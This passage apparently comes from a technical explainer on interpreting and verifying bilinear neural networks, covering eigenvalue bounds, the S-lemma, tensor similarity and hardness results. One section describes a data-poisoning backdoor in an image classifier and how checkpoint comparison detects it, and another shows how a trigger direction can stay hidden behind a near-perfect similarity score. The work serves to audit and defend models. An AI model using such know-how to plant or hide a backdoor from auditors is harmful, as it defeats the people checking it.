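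An eigenvector may also have several meanings. In the "swim" example, the top positive eigenvector responded both to phrases that a verb can follow, such as "love to", and to text about putting on clothes, where "swim" begins "swimsuit". In the digit classifier, the positive and negative parts of one eigenvector for the digit 1 matched 1s with different slants. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg expect this mixing to be worse in language models, where most features are absent from any given input. In their thought experiment, each image contains a small digit in just one of its four corners, and a single eigenvector would probably combine a different pattern for each corner.

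One also can't always interpret an eigenvector without looking at the others. The three images that most activated the top positive eigenvector for the digit 1 were all 4s. The model doesn't confuse the two digits, probably because the top negative eigenvector responds to the horizontal bar of a 4 and cancels the effect, but an analyst who looked only at the top positive eigenvector would have expected it to.

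Perpendicular directions do suit some tasks. *Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias* (Nema, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) studies the same matrix $Q$ in models that learn arithmetic and rotations. It shows that under idealised training, the model learns each perpendicular part of a target matrix independently, so one could later remove a part without disturbing the rest. The proof assumes that training fits $Q$ directly to the target and that $Q$ is already aligned with the target's directions. No comparable result is known for the overlapping features of a language model.

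It may be safer to interpret the space that several eigenvectors span together than to interpret each eigenvector separately. In the 60-degree example, the two eigenvectors span the same plane as $d_1$ and $d_2$, so the plane is correct even though the individual directions are not. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) similarly reports that autoencoders with quadratic features, trained on language model activations, recovered a stable input subspace even though the individual directions differed. Pearce and colleagues instead propose applying sparse dictionary learning to the bilinear tensor itself. The learned directions would not have to be perpendicular, and they would come from the weights instead of from sampled activations.

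## Bounding a bilinear layer's output over all inputs

Pearce and colleagues suggested bounding a layer's outputs by measuring the weights that an explanation leaves out, but nobody appears to have published such a proof for a trained bilinear model. For one layer and one output direction, the proof takes a few lines of linear algebra. The harder parts are choosing which inputs the bound should cover and making it tight enough to be useful.

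### The eigenvalue bound

Let $Q$ be the interaction matrix for the chosen output direction, with largest eigenvalue $\lambda_{\max}$ and smallest eigenvalue $\lambda_{\min}$. The output is the sum of the terms $\lambda_i (v_i^\top x)^2$. Because the eigenvectors are perpendicular and have length 1, the squares $(v_i^\top x)^2$ add up to $\|x\|^2$, the squared length of the input. Replacing every eigenvalue with the largest one can only raise the sum, and replacing every eigenvalue with the smallest one can only lower it. Therefore, for every $x$,

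$$\lambda_{\min}\,\|x\|^2 \;\le\; x^\top Q x \;\le\; \lambda_{\max}\,\|x\|^2$$

Both limits are tight, because an input along the corresponding eigenvector reaches each one. Over a ball of radius $R$, the output ranges from $\lambda_{\min}R^2$ to $\lambda_{\max}R^2$ if the eigenvalues have both signs. If they are all positive, the minimum is 0, at $x = 0$.

The two-input layer with output $2x_1^2 + 2x_1x_2$ has eigenvalues of about 2.414 and −0.414. On the unit disc, its output therefore stays between −0.414 and 2.414. The input $(0.924, 0.383)$ reaches the upper limit, and $(-0.383, 0.924)$ reaches the lower one.

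A cruder method would bound the neuron's two factors separately. On the unit disc, $2x_1$ is at most 2 in size and $x_1 + x_2$ is at most $\sqrt2$, so the output lies between −2.83 and 2.83. These bounds are valid, but the lower one is almost seven times the true minimum, because the two factors never reach their extremes with opposite signs at the same input. Bounding each neuron separately and adding the results is loose for a similar reason, since the separate bounds still add even when two neurons cancel exactly. It is better to add the neurons' matrices first and compute the eigenvalues of the total.

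### Bounding what an explanation leaves out

Suppose an analyst explains the two-input layer using only its top eigenvector. This omits the term $-0.414\,(-0.383x_1 + 0.924x_2)^2$, which lies between $-0.414\,\|x\|^2$ and 0. The explanation therefore never underestimates the output and overestimates it by at most $0.414\,\|x\|^2$.

The same argument works for explanations that do not consist of eigenvectors. If the explanation is $x^\top C x$ for some symmetric matrix $C$, the error is $x^\top (Q - C)\,x$, so the eigenvalue of $Q - C$ with the largest magnitude determines the worst-case error. The matrix $Q - C$ contains the leftover weights that Pearce and colleagues propose to measure. A more common measure of leftover weights is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. It also gives a valid bound, but the bound can be up to $\sqrt d$ times too large, or about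 23 times for a layer with 512 inputs.

The argument requires the explanation to be a quadratic function of $x$. A circuit written in terms of sparse autoencoder features usually isn't quadratic, because the autoencoder computes its feature activations with a nonlinear function and fails to reconstruct part of $x$. An analyst would have to bound the resulting errors separately.

The closest published attempt, *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), concerns ReLU layers. It starts from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that reconstructs the activations of several layers from one set of features, and outlines a proof that bounds the model's loss on its training data. At each neuron, the proof keeps the feature that contributes most and counts the contributions of all other features as error. In a 33-million-parameter model trained on simple stories, the largest feature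 made up only 30% of the total on average, so the error terms were large. The bound was informative for a single MLP layer but vacuous (too loose to rule anything out) for the full model. Adding a penalty to the crosscoder's training raised the largest feature's share to 80% but increased reconstruction loss by 20%.

A bilinear layer avoids the main difficulty in that proof because $Q$ explicitly contains every interaction between features. The bound on its output also covers all vectors of a given length, not only those from a dataset.

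### How normalisation supplies the input set

The eigenvalue bound is useful only with a limit on the length of $x$. In many transformers, the rescaling step before each layer provides one. In RMSNorm, a common form of this step, a learned scale then multiplies each entry of the rescaled vector:

$$z = \frac{r}{\sqrt{\tfrac1d \sum_i r_i^2 + \varepsilon}}, \qquad x = Gz$$

Here $G$ is a diagonal matrix of the learned scales, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The squared length of $z$ is at most $d$, and it is almost exactly $d$ unless $r$ is very small. Since $x^\top Q x = z^\top (GQG)\,z$, the analyst can move the scales into the matrix and use the eigenvalues of $GQG$. If some are positive and some are negative, the layer's output lies between $d\,\lambda_{\min}(GQG)$ and $d\,\lambda_{\max}(GQG)$. These bounds hold for every token sequence, whatever the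 earlier layers compute.

In the two-input example, suppose the learned scales are 1 and 2. Then

$$GQG = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

has eigenvalues $1 \pm \sqrt5$, and with $d = 2$ the output lies between −2.47 and 6.47. An analyst who used the largest scale to cap the length of $x$, and then applied the eigenvalues of $Q$, would get the much wider range from −3.3 to 19.3.

Even the better calculation can give a wide range in a real model. In a model of width 512, the "not-good" feature in the negation circuit has extreme eigenvalues of 0.62 and −0.66. If the feature's matrix already includes the learned scales, normalisation limits its value before the autoencoder's nonlinear step to between about −338 and 317. A text would reach either limit only if it produced a vector pointing exactly along the corresponding eigenvector.

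### Why a high correlation is not a bound

Pearce and colleagues found that two eigenvectors usually predict a feature's value on sampled activations with a correlation above 0.75. This correlation does not limit the error on other inputs. Suppose a layer has 401 inputs, and normalisation fixes the squared length of the input vector at 401. One eigenvalue is 1, 200 are 0.1 and 200 are −0.1. An analyst keeps only the eigenvector with eigenvalue 1.

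Suppose also that ordinary text always produces inputs with a squared component between 100 and 300 along that eigenvector, and that the rest of the input is spread at random over the other 400 directions. The small positive and negative terms then nearly cancel, so the error is typically about 2 or less. If the main component varies evenly over its range, the correlation is above 0.99. But an unusual input could lie entirely within the 200 directions whose eigenvalue is 0.1. For such an input, the explanation predicts 0 and the true output is 40.1. The analyst could have found this worst-case error without sampling any inputs, by multiplying the largest omitted eigenvalue by the squared length of the input.

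*MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) gives a formula for the typical size of such a quadratic. If $x$ is a random point on the unit sphere and $B$ is a symmetric matrix, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(x^\top Bx)^2\big] = \frac{(\operatorname{tr} B)^2 + 2\|B\|_F^2}{d(d+2)}$$

where $\operatorname{tr} B$ is the sum of the eigenvalues and $\|B\|_F^2$ is the sum of their squares. For the omitted eigenvalues above, the formula gives a typical error of 2.8 on a random input of the same length, about 14 times smaller than the worst case. With equal numbers of positive and negative eigenvalues of one size, this ratio grows roughly with the square root of the dimension, so random tests become less informative about the worst case as layers get wider.

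The published numbers for the negation circuit allow a rough estimate of how much two eigenvectors leave out. Interactions between different input features have a standard deviation of 0.004. If these features point in roughly random directions in the layer's 512 dimensions, the squared eigenvalues of $Q$ add up to about $(0.004 \times 512)^2 \approx 4.2$. The two large eigenvalues contribute only about 0.8 to this sum. On random inputs, a prediction from those two eigenvectors would have a correlation of about 0.44 with the true value, compared with the 0.66 that Pearce and colleagues measured on text. If the estimate is right, the two eigenvectors do well on text partly because text tends to produce inputs with large components along them, which unusual text might not do.

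### When one class always beats another

A user of a classifier might want to know whether class $a$ always scores higher than class $b$. With a single bilinear layer and no biases, the difference between the two scores is $x^\top (Q_a - Q_b)\,x$. Class $a$ therefore scores higher on every nonzero input exactly when all the eigenvalues of $Q_a - Q_b$ are positive.

Let the score of $a$ be $2x_1^2 + 2x_1x_2$, as before, and let the score of $b$ be $x_2^2$. Then

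$$Q_a - Q_b = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

which has eigenvalues of about 2.30 and −1.30. Class $a$ wins at $(1, 0)$ and class $b$ wins at $(0, 1)$, so the claim is false. It will be false for almost any pair of classes in a useful classifier, because if it were true, the model would never choose $b$.

Restricting inputs to a smaller ball around zero doesn't help, because halving the input divides both scores by four and doesn't change which is higher. If $b$ scores higher anywhere, it also does so at points arbitrarily close to zero. The user has to exclude some directions, for example by asking only about inputs near a particular image.

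*Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks* (Alexandr, Duan and Montúfar, 2026) studies this kind of restriction for networks whose outputs are polynomials. It measures the distance from a test input to the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes. Every input closer than this to the test input gets the same prediction. In the example, the two scores are equal along two lines through the origin, with slopes of about −0.73 and 2.73. The nearer line is 0.59 away from $(1, 0)$, so $a$ beats $b$ at every input closer than that.

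With ten classes, the user has to compare the predicted class with each of the other nine. Alexandr and colleagues prove that the user can find the distance to each two-class boundary separately and take the smallest, as long as one class scores higher than all the others on the test input. Each comparison can leave out the other eight classes, which makes the equations smaller without changing the answer.

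### What one quadratic constraint makes possible

Another natural restriction is to inputs that point in roughly the right direction. Suppose the user asks only about inputs within about 33 degrees of the $x_1$ axis, on either side of the origin. These are the inputs with $x_1^2 \ge 0.7\,\|x\|^2$, or equivalently $0.3x_1^2 - 0.7x_2^2 \ge 0$. The difference between the scores can be written as

$$2x_1^2 + 2x_1x_2 - x_2^2 = 4\,(0.3x_1^2 - 0.7x_2^2) + (0.8x_1^2 + 2x_1x_2 + 1.8x_2^2)$$

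The first bracket is never negative on the allowed inputs. The second is positive for every nonzero input, because both eigenvalues of its matrix are positive. Class $a$ therefore scores higher than $b$ on every nonzero input in the allowed directions. Anyone can check this proof by multiplying out the brackets and computing two eigenvalues.

The only creative step was choosing the multiplier 4, and a computer can search for it efficiently. A theorem called the S-lemma guarantees that the search will succeed if the claim is true, so if no multiplier works, the claim is false. Yakubovich proved the theorem in 1971 (*Strong Duality for Generalized Trust Region Subproblem*, 2014). Under the S-lemma, if one quadratic function is never negative wherever a single quadratic constraint holds, then some nonnegative multiplier proves it in the way shown above, provided that at least one point satisfies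 the constraint strictly.

The S-lemma also covers layers with biases and balls that are not centred on zero. With biases, the eigenvalues of the enlarged matrix still give a bound, but this bound may be loose because it allows the appended entry to take values other than 1. Finding the best multiplier in the S-lemma gives the exact maximum over the ball.

Normalised inputs have nearly fixed length, so they lie in a thin shell. Describing that shell requires both a lower and an upper limit on the length. *Strong Duality for Generalized Trust Region Subproblem* extends the lemma to a quadratic function constrained to lie between two limits, under some further conditions.

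### Why boxes are harder

Images usually have a different kind of limit. Each pixel lies between 0 and 1, so the allowed inputs form a box, which generally makes an exact answer much harder to compute. *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization* (2010) describes the S-lemma as essentially the boundary between problems of this kind that one can solve exactly and those that become difficult.

According to *On Exact and Inexact RLT and SDP-RLT Relaxations of Quadratic Programs* (2023), minimising a quadratic function over a box takes polynomial time if its matrix has no negative eigenvalues. Otherwise the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the number of inputs. The polynomial-time case isn't much help for the class comparison without biases, because if $Q_a - Q_b$ has no negative eigenvalues, $a$ never scores lower than $b$ on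 any input, inside the box or outside it.

The problem is hard partly because the minimum may lie at a corner, and a box over 784 pixels has $2^{784}$, or about $10^{236}$, corners. The number of constraints also matters. *Trust Region Subproblem with a Fixed Number of Additional Linear Inequality Constraints* (2013) shows that the problem over a ball remains solvable in polynomial time when a fixed number of linear constraints is added. It becomes NP-hard once the number of constraints can exceed the dimension, and a box needs two per pixel. These are worst-case results, so a particular trained layer may be easier. *A second-order cone representable class of nonconvex quadratic programs* (2025) looks for conditions under which the box problem has an efficient exact solution.

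A user who needs only a valid bound can enclose the box in a ball. If each of 784 pixels may change by at most $\epsilon$, the smallest enclosing ball has radius $28\epsilon$. That ball also contains images in which one pixel has changed by $28\epsilon$, so the bound may be very loose.

Abad Rocamora, Sahin and colleagues (2022), in *Sound and Complete Verification of Polynomial Networks*, use eigenvalues to get a tighter bound. They take the difference between the scores and add a term that is never positive inside the box, so the new function is never larger than the original there. They make the term large enough to cancel the most negative eigenvalue, which makes the new function convex (bowl-shaped) and its minimum easy to find. If that minimum is positive, $a$ has the higher score throughout the box. Otherwise the algorithm splits the box in two and tries again on each half, and in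 the worst case the number of pieces can become very large.

For the two-class example, take the box in which each entry differs from $(1, 0)$ by at most 0.3. The most negative eigenvalue is −1.30, so the method minimises

$$2x_1^2 + 2x_1x_2 - x_2^2 + 1.30\,\big[(x_1 - 0.7)(x_1 - 1.3) + (x_2 + 0.3)(x_2 - 0.3)\big]$$

The minimum is 0.47, at the corner $(0.7, -0.3)$. The added term is zero at every corner, so the bound is exact in this case. Because the bound is positive, $a$ beats $b$ everywhere in the box, and proving this requires no splitting.

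### From a bounded quantity to behaviour

In a one-layer classifier, the bound applies to the difference between two class scores, which determines the model's choice between those classes. In a middle layer of a language model, the bounded quantity is one number among many. The layer adds its output to what earlier layers have produced, and later layers may amplify or cancel it.

The bound also needs an interpretation. A bound on the "not-good" feature, for example, applies to only one direction in the layer's output, and the feature's name is based on sampled texts. To conclude that the layer never strongly promotes positive words, one would also have to show that the direction has the same effect on unusual texts and that no other direction promotes positive words. Interpretation is difficult even in networks designed to make this algebra possible. In a post on the forum LessWrong, loganriggs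 reports struggling to reverse-engineer a language task and some toy algorithmic tasks in such networks, and being unable so far to interpret one the size of GPT-2 small, the smallest version of OpenAI's 2019 language model.

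## Comparing whole bilinear networks without data

A bound on one layer doesn't determine what the whole network does. But in a network made only of bilinear layers, each layer computes a polynomial, and composing polynomials gives another polynomial, so the weights define a single polynomial for the whole network. A deep network's polynomial has too many coefficients to write out, but researchers can still compute some quantities that depend on all of them, including a measure of how similar two networks are. The largest output over a set of inputs is much harder to compute.

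### How depth raises the degree

One bilinear layer produces sums of products of two input entries. A second layer multiplies two such sums, so its outputs have degree 4, and a third layer brings the degree to 8. In general, $L$ layers give degree $2^L$. Appending a constant 1 to each layer's input lets the network also use terms of lower degree.

Suppose the first layer computes $h_1 = x_1^2$ and $h_2 = x_2^2$, and the second layer multiplies them. The network's output is $x_1^2x_2^2$. For any two-layer network, substituting the first layer's tensor $B^{(1)}$ into the second layer's tensor $B^{(2)}$ gives the tensor of the whole network:

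$$T_{kijlm} = \sum_{a,b} B^{(2)}_{kab}\,B^{(1)}_{aij}\,B^{(1)}_{blm}$$

The formula has the shape of a tree. The second layer's tensor is at the root, and each of its two inputs leads to a copy of the first layer's tensor. A three-layer network's tree has $1 + 2 + 4 = 7$ tensors, but only three different ones, one for each layer.

Three layers of width 256, each with a 1 appended to its input, contain about 395,000 weights in their $W$ and $V$ matrices. The full tensor would have $257^8$, or about $1.9 \times 10^{19}$, entries for each output. Another layer would add about 132,000 weights and square the number of entries. Any analysis of such a network therefore has to use the tree without expanding it.

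### Inner products one layer at a time

The inner product of two tensors is the sum of the products of their matching entries, so a tensor's inner product with itself is its squared Frobenius norm. *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues, 2025) uses the tree to compute such inner products without expanding either tensor.

The method relies on the identity $\langle p \otimes q, r \otimes s\rangle = \langle p, r\rangle\langle q, s\rangle$. Each neuron in a bilinear layer multiplies two quantities from the layer below, so the inner products between two networks' neurons can be computed from the inner products one layer down.

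The calculation keeps a Gram matrix $G$, which is a table of inner products. Its entry in row $a$ and column $b$ compares hidden entry $a$ of the first network with hidden entry $b$ of the second. Both networks receive the same input, so $G$ starts as the identity matrix. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues print the update for a bilinear layer. With $W$, $V$ and $P$ for the first network's matrices and primes for the second's, it is

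$$E = (WGW'^\top) \odot (VGV'^\top) + (WGV'^\top) \odot (VGW'^\top), \qquad G \leftarrow P\,E\,P'^\top$$

The second term of $E$ is there because swapping a layer's two matrices leaves its function unchanged. After the last layer, each diagonal entry of $G$ compares one output across the two networks, and these entries sum to the networks' inner product, up to a constant factor.

The amount of computation grows linearly with depth. In the more general version by Dooms and colleagues, it grows with the fourth power of the width, but they find memory a tighter limit than running time. The number of entries their version stores is the cube of the width, so a width of 4,096 would require about 275 gigabytes in 32-bit precision.

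### Which hidden directions matter to the whole network

Dooms and colleagues use Gram matrices to simplify a single network. Working up from the input, they first rewrite each layer so that its rows are perpendicular and have length 1, and they pass the leftover matrix to the next layer, which keeps the network's function the same. Then they work down from the output and compute a Gram matrix at each connection between layers, comparing the network with itself. The eigenvectors of this matrix are hidden directions, and each eigenvalue measures how much its direction contributes to the whole network's tensor. They drop the directions with the smallest eigenvalues. A theorem guarantees that, for any relative error $\epsilon$ the user chooses, they can keep enough directions that the Frobenius norm of the change is at most $\epsilon$ times the norm of the original tensor.

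They tested the method on a three-layer network that classifies digits with about 85% accuracy in SVHN, a dataset of house numbers cropped from street photographs. Removing about 70% of the network's hidden directions did not lower the accuracy, and removing about 90% lowered it slightly.

An analyst who examined the layers separately would have missed this structure. The table compares the effective number of dimensions at each connection when the ranking uses one layer's weights and when it uses the whole network:

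| Connection | After the embedding | After layer 1 | After layer 2 | After layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer at a time | 83.4 | 165.9 | 100.5 | 229.2 |
| Whole network | 2.1 | 3.3 | 13.3 | 5.7 |

The simplified network was also easier to interpret. In the first two layers, about 90% of the weight (measured by the norm) was on products with the appended constant 1, so these layers were nearly linear. This made it possible to trace the top eigenvector for each digit in the third layer back through the first two as if they were linear. The resulting images looked like typical digits.

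This near-linearity makes the network an easy case. It behaves much like a single bilinear layer with some linear processing before it. A one-layer version reached 83.8% accuracy, compared with 85.4% for three layers. Dooms and colleagues expect deeper models to combine features across layers in more complicated ways that are harder to interpret.

### Attention made of products

A language model also needs attention, and the usual kind isn't a polynomial. It turns scores into proportions with the softmax function, which uses exponentials and a division. Bilinear attention computes two sets of scores with separate weight matrices and multiplies them entry by entry:

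$$(X^\top Q_1^\top K_1 X) \odot (X^\top Q_2^\top K_2 X)$$

The columns of $X$ are the vectors at the positions in the text. Each score multiplies an entry from one position by an entry from another, so the product of two scores has degree 4. The layer then uses these products to weight transformed copies of the vectors, which adds a fifth factor. One bilinear attention layer therefore has degree 5, and two stacked layers have degree 25.

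In *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant* (2026), loganriggs explains that the matrix of softmax attention weights can have a rank as high as the number of tokens in the text, while the size of the attention head caps the rank of the bilinear version. On long texts, a single softmax head can therefore produce some attention patterns that a single bilinear head can't.

Normalisation is another obstacle, because dividing a vector by its length isn't a polynomial operation either. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues avoid most of the problem in their language model by normalising only once, before the output, with a single number computed from the first token. Some of the larger models that loganriggs trained also normalise the vectors that attention compares, so the algebra doesn't cover a small part of each of those models.

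### Tensor similarity step by step

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues propose tensor similarity, a cosine similarity between whole networks. The calculation is easiest to follow for two bilinear layers without biases, each with one output.

The first step is to make each interaction matrix symmetric. Otherwise, swapping the two factors of the neuron $2x_1(x_1 + x_2)$ would give a matrix whose cosine similarity to the original is only 0.5.

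The second step is to average the product of the two outputs over random inputs whose entries are independent standard normal variables. The average has an exact formula. For symmetric matrices $A$ and $B$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(x^\top A x)(x^\top B x)\big] = \operatorname{tr}A\,\operatorname{tr}B + 2\operatorname{tr}(AB)$$

where the trace, $\operatorname{tr}$, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The formula follows from Isserlis' theorem, by which the average of a product of normal variables is a sum over all ways of pairing them up. The product here contains four input entries, two from each network, and there are three ways to pair four things. Pairing the entries within each network gives $\operatorname{tr}A\,\operatorname{tr}B$, and the two ways of pairing across the networks each give $\operatorname{tr}(AB)$.

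The last step is to divide by the size of each network, measured in the same way. If $\langle A, B\rangle$ stands for the average above, then

$$\mathrm{sim}(A,B) = \frac{\langle A, B\rangle}{\sqrt{\langle A, A\rangle\,\langle B, B\rangle}}$$

Let $A$ be the matrix of $2x_1^2 + 2x_1x_2$ and $B$ the matrix of $2x_1x_2$. Then $\operatorname{tr}A = 2$, $\operatorname{tr}B = 0$ and $\operatorname{tr}(AB) = 2$, so $\langle A, B\rangle = 4$. The same formula gives $\langle A, A\rangle = 16$ and $\langle B, B\rangle = 4$, so the similarity is $4/\sqrt{64} = 0.5$.

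If the networks have several outputs, one adds up the averages for matching outputs before dividing. One can also compare a single output of each network, which Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues call a slice. Polynomials of higher degree need more pairings. Two outputs of degree 4 need 105, and two of degree 8 need about two million, but many of these pairings give equal terms. For fully symmetric tensors, only three different terms remain at degree 4 and five at degree 8.

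### What a score of exactly 1 means

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues prove that the similarity is 1 exactly when one network's function is a positive multiple of the other's. Although the score is an average, a score of 1 guarantees this relationship on every input. It means that some rescaling of one network makes the mean squared difference between the outputs zero. That difference is a polynomial, and a polynomial with a mean square of zero over normally distributed inputs must be zero everywhere, including on inputs that would almost never occur in a random draw.

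The positive factor can still matter in use. Multiplying all of a classifier's scores by 10 doesn't change which class has the highest score, but it changes the model's confidence. With two classes, softmax gives the first a probability of 73% if the scores are 1 and 0, and 99.995% if they are 10 and 0.

For deep networks, the practical method provides only half of this guarantee. The theorem assumes a tensor that is symmetric in all its inputs at once. Symmetrising the full tensor would require writing it out, so Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues symmetrise each layer separately. The layer-by-layer update in their appendix includes only pairings across the two networks, so it omits terms such as $\operatorname{tr}A\,\operatorname{tr}B$.

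The layer-by-layer update can give a low score to two networks that compute the same function. For example, suppose one network computes $x_1^2$ and $x_2^2$ in its first layer and multiplies them in its second, while another computes $x_1x_2$ and then squares it. Both output $x_1^2x_2^2$ on every input, so their similarity over Gaussian inputs is 1. The update gives 0, because neither $x_1^2$ nor $x_2^2$ has any coefficient in common with $x_1x_2$, which makes the first Gram matrix zero. A score of 1 from the update still proves that two deep networks compute the same function up to a positive factor.

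### Finding a backdoor by comparing checkpoints

The backdoor experiment used a model with a single bilinear layer, trained on SVHN. After ordinary training, the researchers added a small black diamond to the upper right corner of 10% of the training images and changed the labels of those images to 9. The model then classified 96% of images with the diamond as 9, and its accuracy on clean test images was still 81%.

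The researchers saved checkpoints, which are copies of the model at different points in training, and compared every pair. They summarised each measure by the average similarity between checkpoints on the same side of the attack minus the average similarity between checkpoints on opposite sides. A larger number means a sharper change:

| What the measure compares | Shift at the attack |
|---|---|
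| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Raw weight matrices | 0.15 |
| Whole networks, by tensor similarity | 0.24 |
| The output for digit 9, by tensor similarity | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |

Comparing outputs on images with the diamond gives the clearest result, but it requires already knowing the trigger. Tensor similarity used no images, and the slice for digit 9 pointed to the class the attack targeted but did not reveal the diamond.

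The comparison also needs a reference model. An auditor who receives only a finished model that already contains the backdoor has no clean checkpoint to compare it with. Even with a clean checkpoint, the auditor would have to know how much further training on clean data changes the score. Khilar's method, which also looks for backdoors in the difference between two models, needed several clean fine-tunes for this reason.

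### Following a model through training

An experiment on forgetting did include such a control. The researchers trained a model on the digits 0 to 4, then added one digit at a time until it had learned all ten. They continued training on all ten as a control, then removed the 9s from the training data, and finally put them back. The slice for digit 9 had nearly the same function in all stages without 9s. In the stages with 9s, including the control, its function was nearly perpendicular to that one (a similarity near 0), so restarting training was not enough to cause the change. Comparisons of outputs and of raw weights showed much weaker patterns.

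The researchers also trained a second model from different random starting weights. They measured how its tensor changed when it learned the digit 9 by subtracting the earlier tensor from the later one. The first model's similarity to this difference rose when the first model learned 9, fell when it forgot 9, and rose again when it relearned it. A change measured in one model can therefore help to identify the same change in another.

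In the modular addition experiment, a one-layer model learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. Models trained on this task often show grokking, in which they first memorise the training examples and only much later start answering new ones correctly. The similarities between checkpoints formed three blocks, for the random start, the memorising phase and the final solution. The similarities also showed that the model kept changing after its accuracy on new examples reached 100%. The frequencies in its weights, which form the known solution to this task, settled only near the end of training.

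The largest test used a two-layer attention-only transformer with 2.9 million parameters, trained on about 3.9 billion tokens from The Pile, a large text dataset. Across 101 checkpoints, the other measures separated only the earliest ones from the rest, while tensor similarity showed several distinct phases with sharp transitions. Nobody knows which mechanisms changed at those transitions, so the experiment shows that tensor similarity can detect changes that the other measures miss, but not that each change matters. This was also the only one of the four experiments that used a deep network, and in deep networks the score can drop even when the function has not changed.

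### A score just below 1

A score of 0.9999 is compatible with a large difference on particular inputs. The following example, constructed for illustration and not taken from any of the papers, has 1,000 input dimensions. Network $A$ computes $\|x\|^2$, so its matrix is the identity. Network $B$ adds a strong response to one direction $v$ of length 1, so its matrix is $I + 10\,vv^\top$. The traces are 1,000 and 1,010, and the formula gives

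$$\mathrm{sim}(A,B) = \frac{1{,}012{,}020}{\sqrt{1{,}002{,}000 \times 1{,}022{,}340}} \approx 0.9999$$

On an input along $v$, however, $B$'s output is 11 times $A$'s. If $v$ were the direction of a backdoor trigger, a user who read 0.9999 as "practically the same" would miss the backdoor.

The direction $v$ has little effect on the average because random inputs in many dimensions almost never point along a given direction. A theorem in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* implies that the chance of a random direction having more than half of its squared length along $v$ shrinks exponentially with the dimension, and is below $10^{-50}$ in 1,024 dimensions. The gap between the score and 1 also shrinks as the network gets wider. With 10,000 dimensions and the same $v$, the score would be about 0.999999.

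The exact formula matters here too. The layer-by-layer update, which leaves out $\operatorname{tr}A\,\operatorname{tr}B$, gives 0.95 for the original pair. That value is easier to notice, but one still can't infer the factor of 11 from it.

For a single layer, the score does imply a worst-case bound. Let $s$ be the similarity, and rescale $A$ to match $B$ as closely as possible on average. The mean squared difference is then $(1 - s^2)\langle B, B\rangle$. By the formula for quadratics, it is also at least twice the square of any eigenvalue of the difference matrix. The two outputs therefore differ by at most

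$$\sqrt{\tfrac12(1-s^2)\,\langle B, B\rangle}\;\|x\|^2$$

In the example, this is about $10\,\|x\|^2$, which is almost exactly the true worst case and ten times the output of $A$. The score would have to be within about $10^{-10}$ of 1 to guarantee a difference of at most 1% of $\|x\|^2$. 32-bit arithmetic keeps about seven significant digits, so it can't resolve such a gap. Computing the eigenvalues of the difference matrix is easier and gives the exact worst case.

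### Gaussian inputs and real inputs

Real inputs don't follow the distribution that tensor similarity averages over. The modular addition model, for example, receives 226 numbers. One of the first 113 is 1, one of the last 113 is 1, and the rest are 0. A quadratic function of 226 variables has 25,651 possible products, counting squares. Of these, 12,656 multiply two different entries from the same half, so they are zero on every valid input. Their coefficients never affect an answer but still count towards the similarity, so two models could agree on all 12,769 valid inputs and still have a score well below 1.

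Some of the change that tensor similarity detected late in training could be of this kind, but not all of it, because the model's loss was still falling.

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues tested how much the choice of distribution matters in a small case. They trained one-layer networks to find the second-largest of four numbers, using nine different input distributions, and compared tensor similarity with the similarity of the networks' outputs. The correlation between the two measures was above 0.9 for eight distributions, but 0.61 for the ninth, in which the last number was always −10. With that distribution, the last number was almost never the second-largest, so the networks learned never to choose it, and many of their weights had no effect on the answers.

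This test had only four input dimensions, few enough for random inputs to come reasonably close to every direction, so it provides little evidence about a network with hundreds of dimensions. An analyst could instead use a Gaussian distribution with the variances and correlations of recorded activations, but the score would then depend on a sample, and inputs in unusual directions would count even less.

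### Why the worst case gets harder with depth

For one output of one bilinear layer, the largest eigenvalue gives the exact maximum over a ball. Nothing comparable exists for deeper networks. According to *Convergence of SDP hierarchies for polynomial optimization on the hypersphere* (2012), maximising a polynomial over a sphere is easy up to degree 2 and NP-hard for degree 3 and above.

The proof for degree 3 turns a question about graphs into one about a polynomial. A clique is a set of points in a graph in which every pair is joined by an edge, and finding the size of the largest clique is NP-hard. Give every point $i$ a variable $u_i$ and every edge a variable $w_{ij}$, and define

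$$p(u,w) = \sum_{\text{edges } ij} u_i\,u_j\,w_{ij}$$

Let $M$ be the maximum of $p$ over all vectors $(u,w)$ of length 1, and let $\omega$ be the number of points in the largest clique. Then

$$M^2 = \frac{2}{27}\Big(1 - \frac1\omega\Big)$$

For a single edge, $\omega = 2$ and $M^2 = 1/27$. For a triangle, $\omega = 3$ and $M^2 = 4/81$. An algorithm that quickly finds $M$ for every graph would therefore also quickly find the size of the largest clique. *Self-concordance is NP-hard* (2013) proves a result of this form, following an unpublished manuscript by Nesterov.

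*Grassmannian optimization is NP-hard* (2024) explains that, unless P = NP, Nesterov's result also rules out an algorithm that can approximate the maximum to within any chosen relative error in time polynomial in both the number of variables and the inverse of the error. Less is known about cruder approximations, and *Some Applications and Limitations of Convex Optimization Hierarchies* (2025) still describes the problem on the sphere as "poorly understood".

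Hillar and Lim (2009), in *Most Tensor Problems are NP-Hard*, show that many other questions become hard when matrices are replaced by three-way arrays. One of their results applies even to a single bilinear layer. The greatest length the layer's output vector can reach on inputs of length 1, with no output direction fixed, is the spectral norm of the layer's tensor. Hillar and Lim prove that this norm is NP-hard to compute or even to approximate, and that symmetry in the tensor doesn't make it easier.

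They also show that it is NP-hard to decide whether a polynomial whose terms all have degree 4 is ever negative. With one bilinear layer, a user can use the eigenvalues of one matrix to check whether class $a$ always scores at least as high as class $b$. With two layers, the difference between the two scores is a polynomial of this kind. Two bilinear layers with enough neurons can produce any such polynomial, so no efficient method can do this check for every two-layer network unless P = NP.

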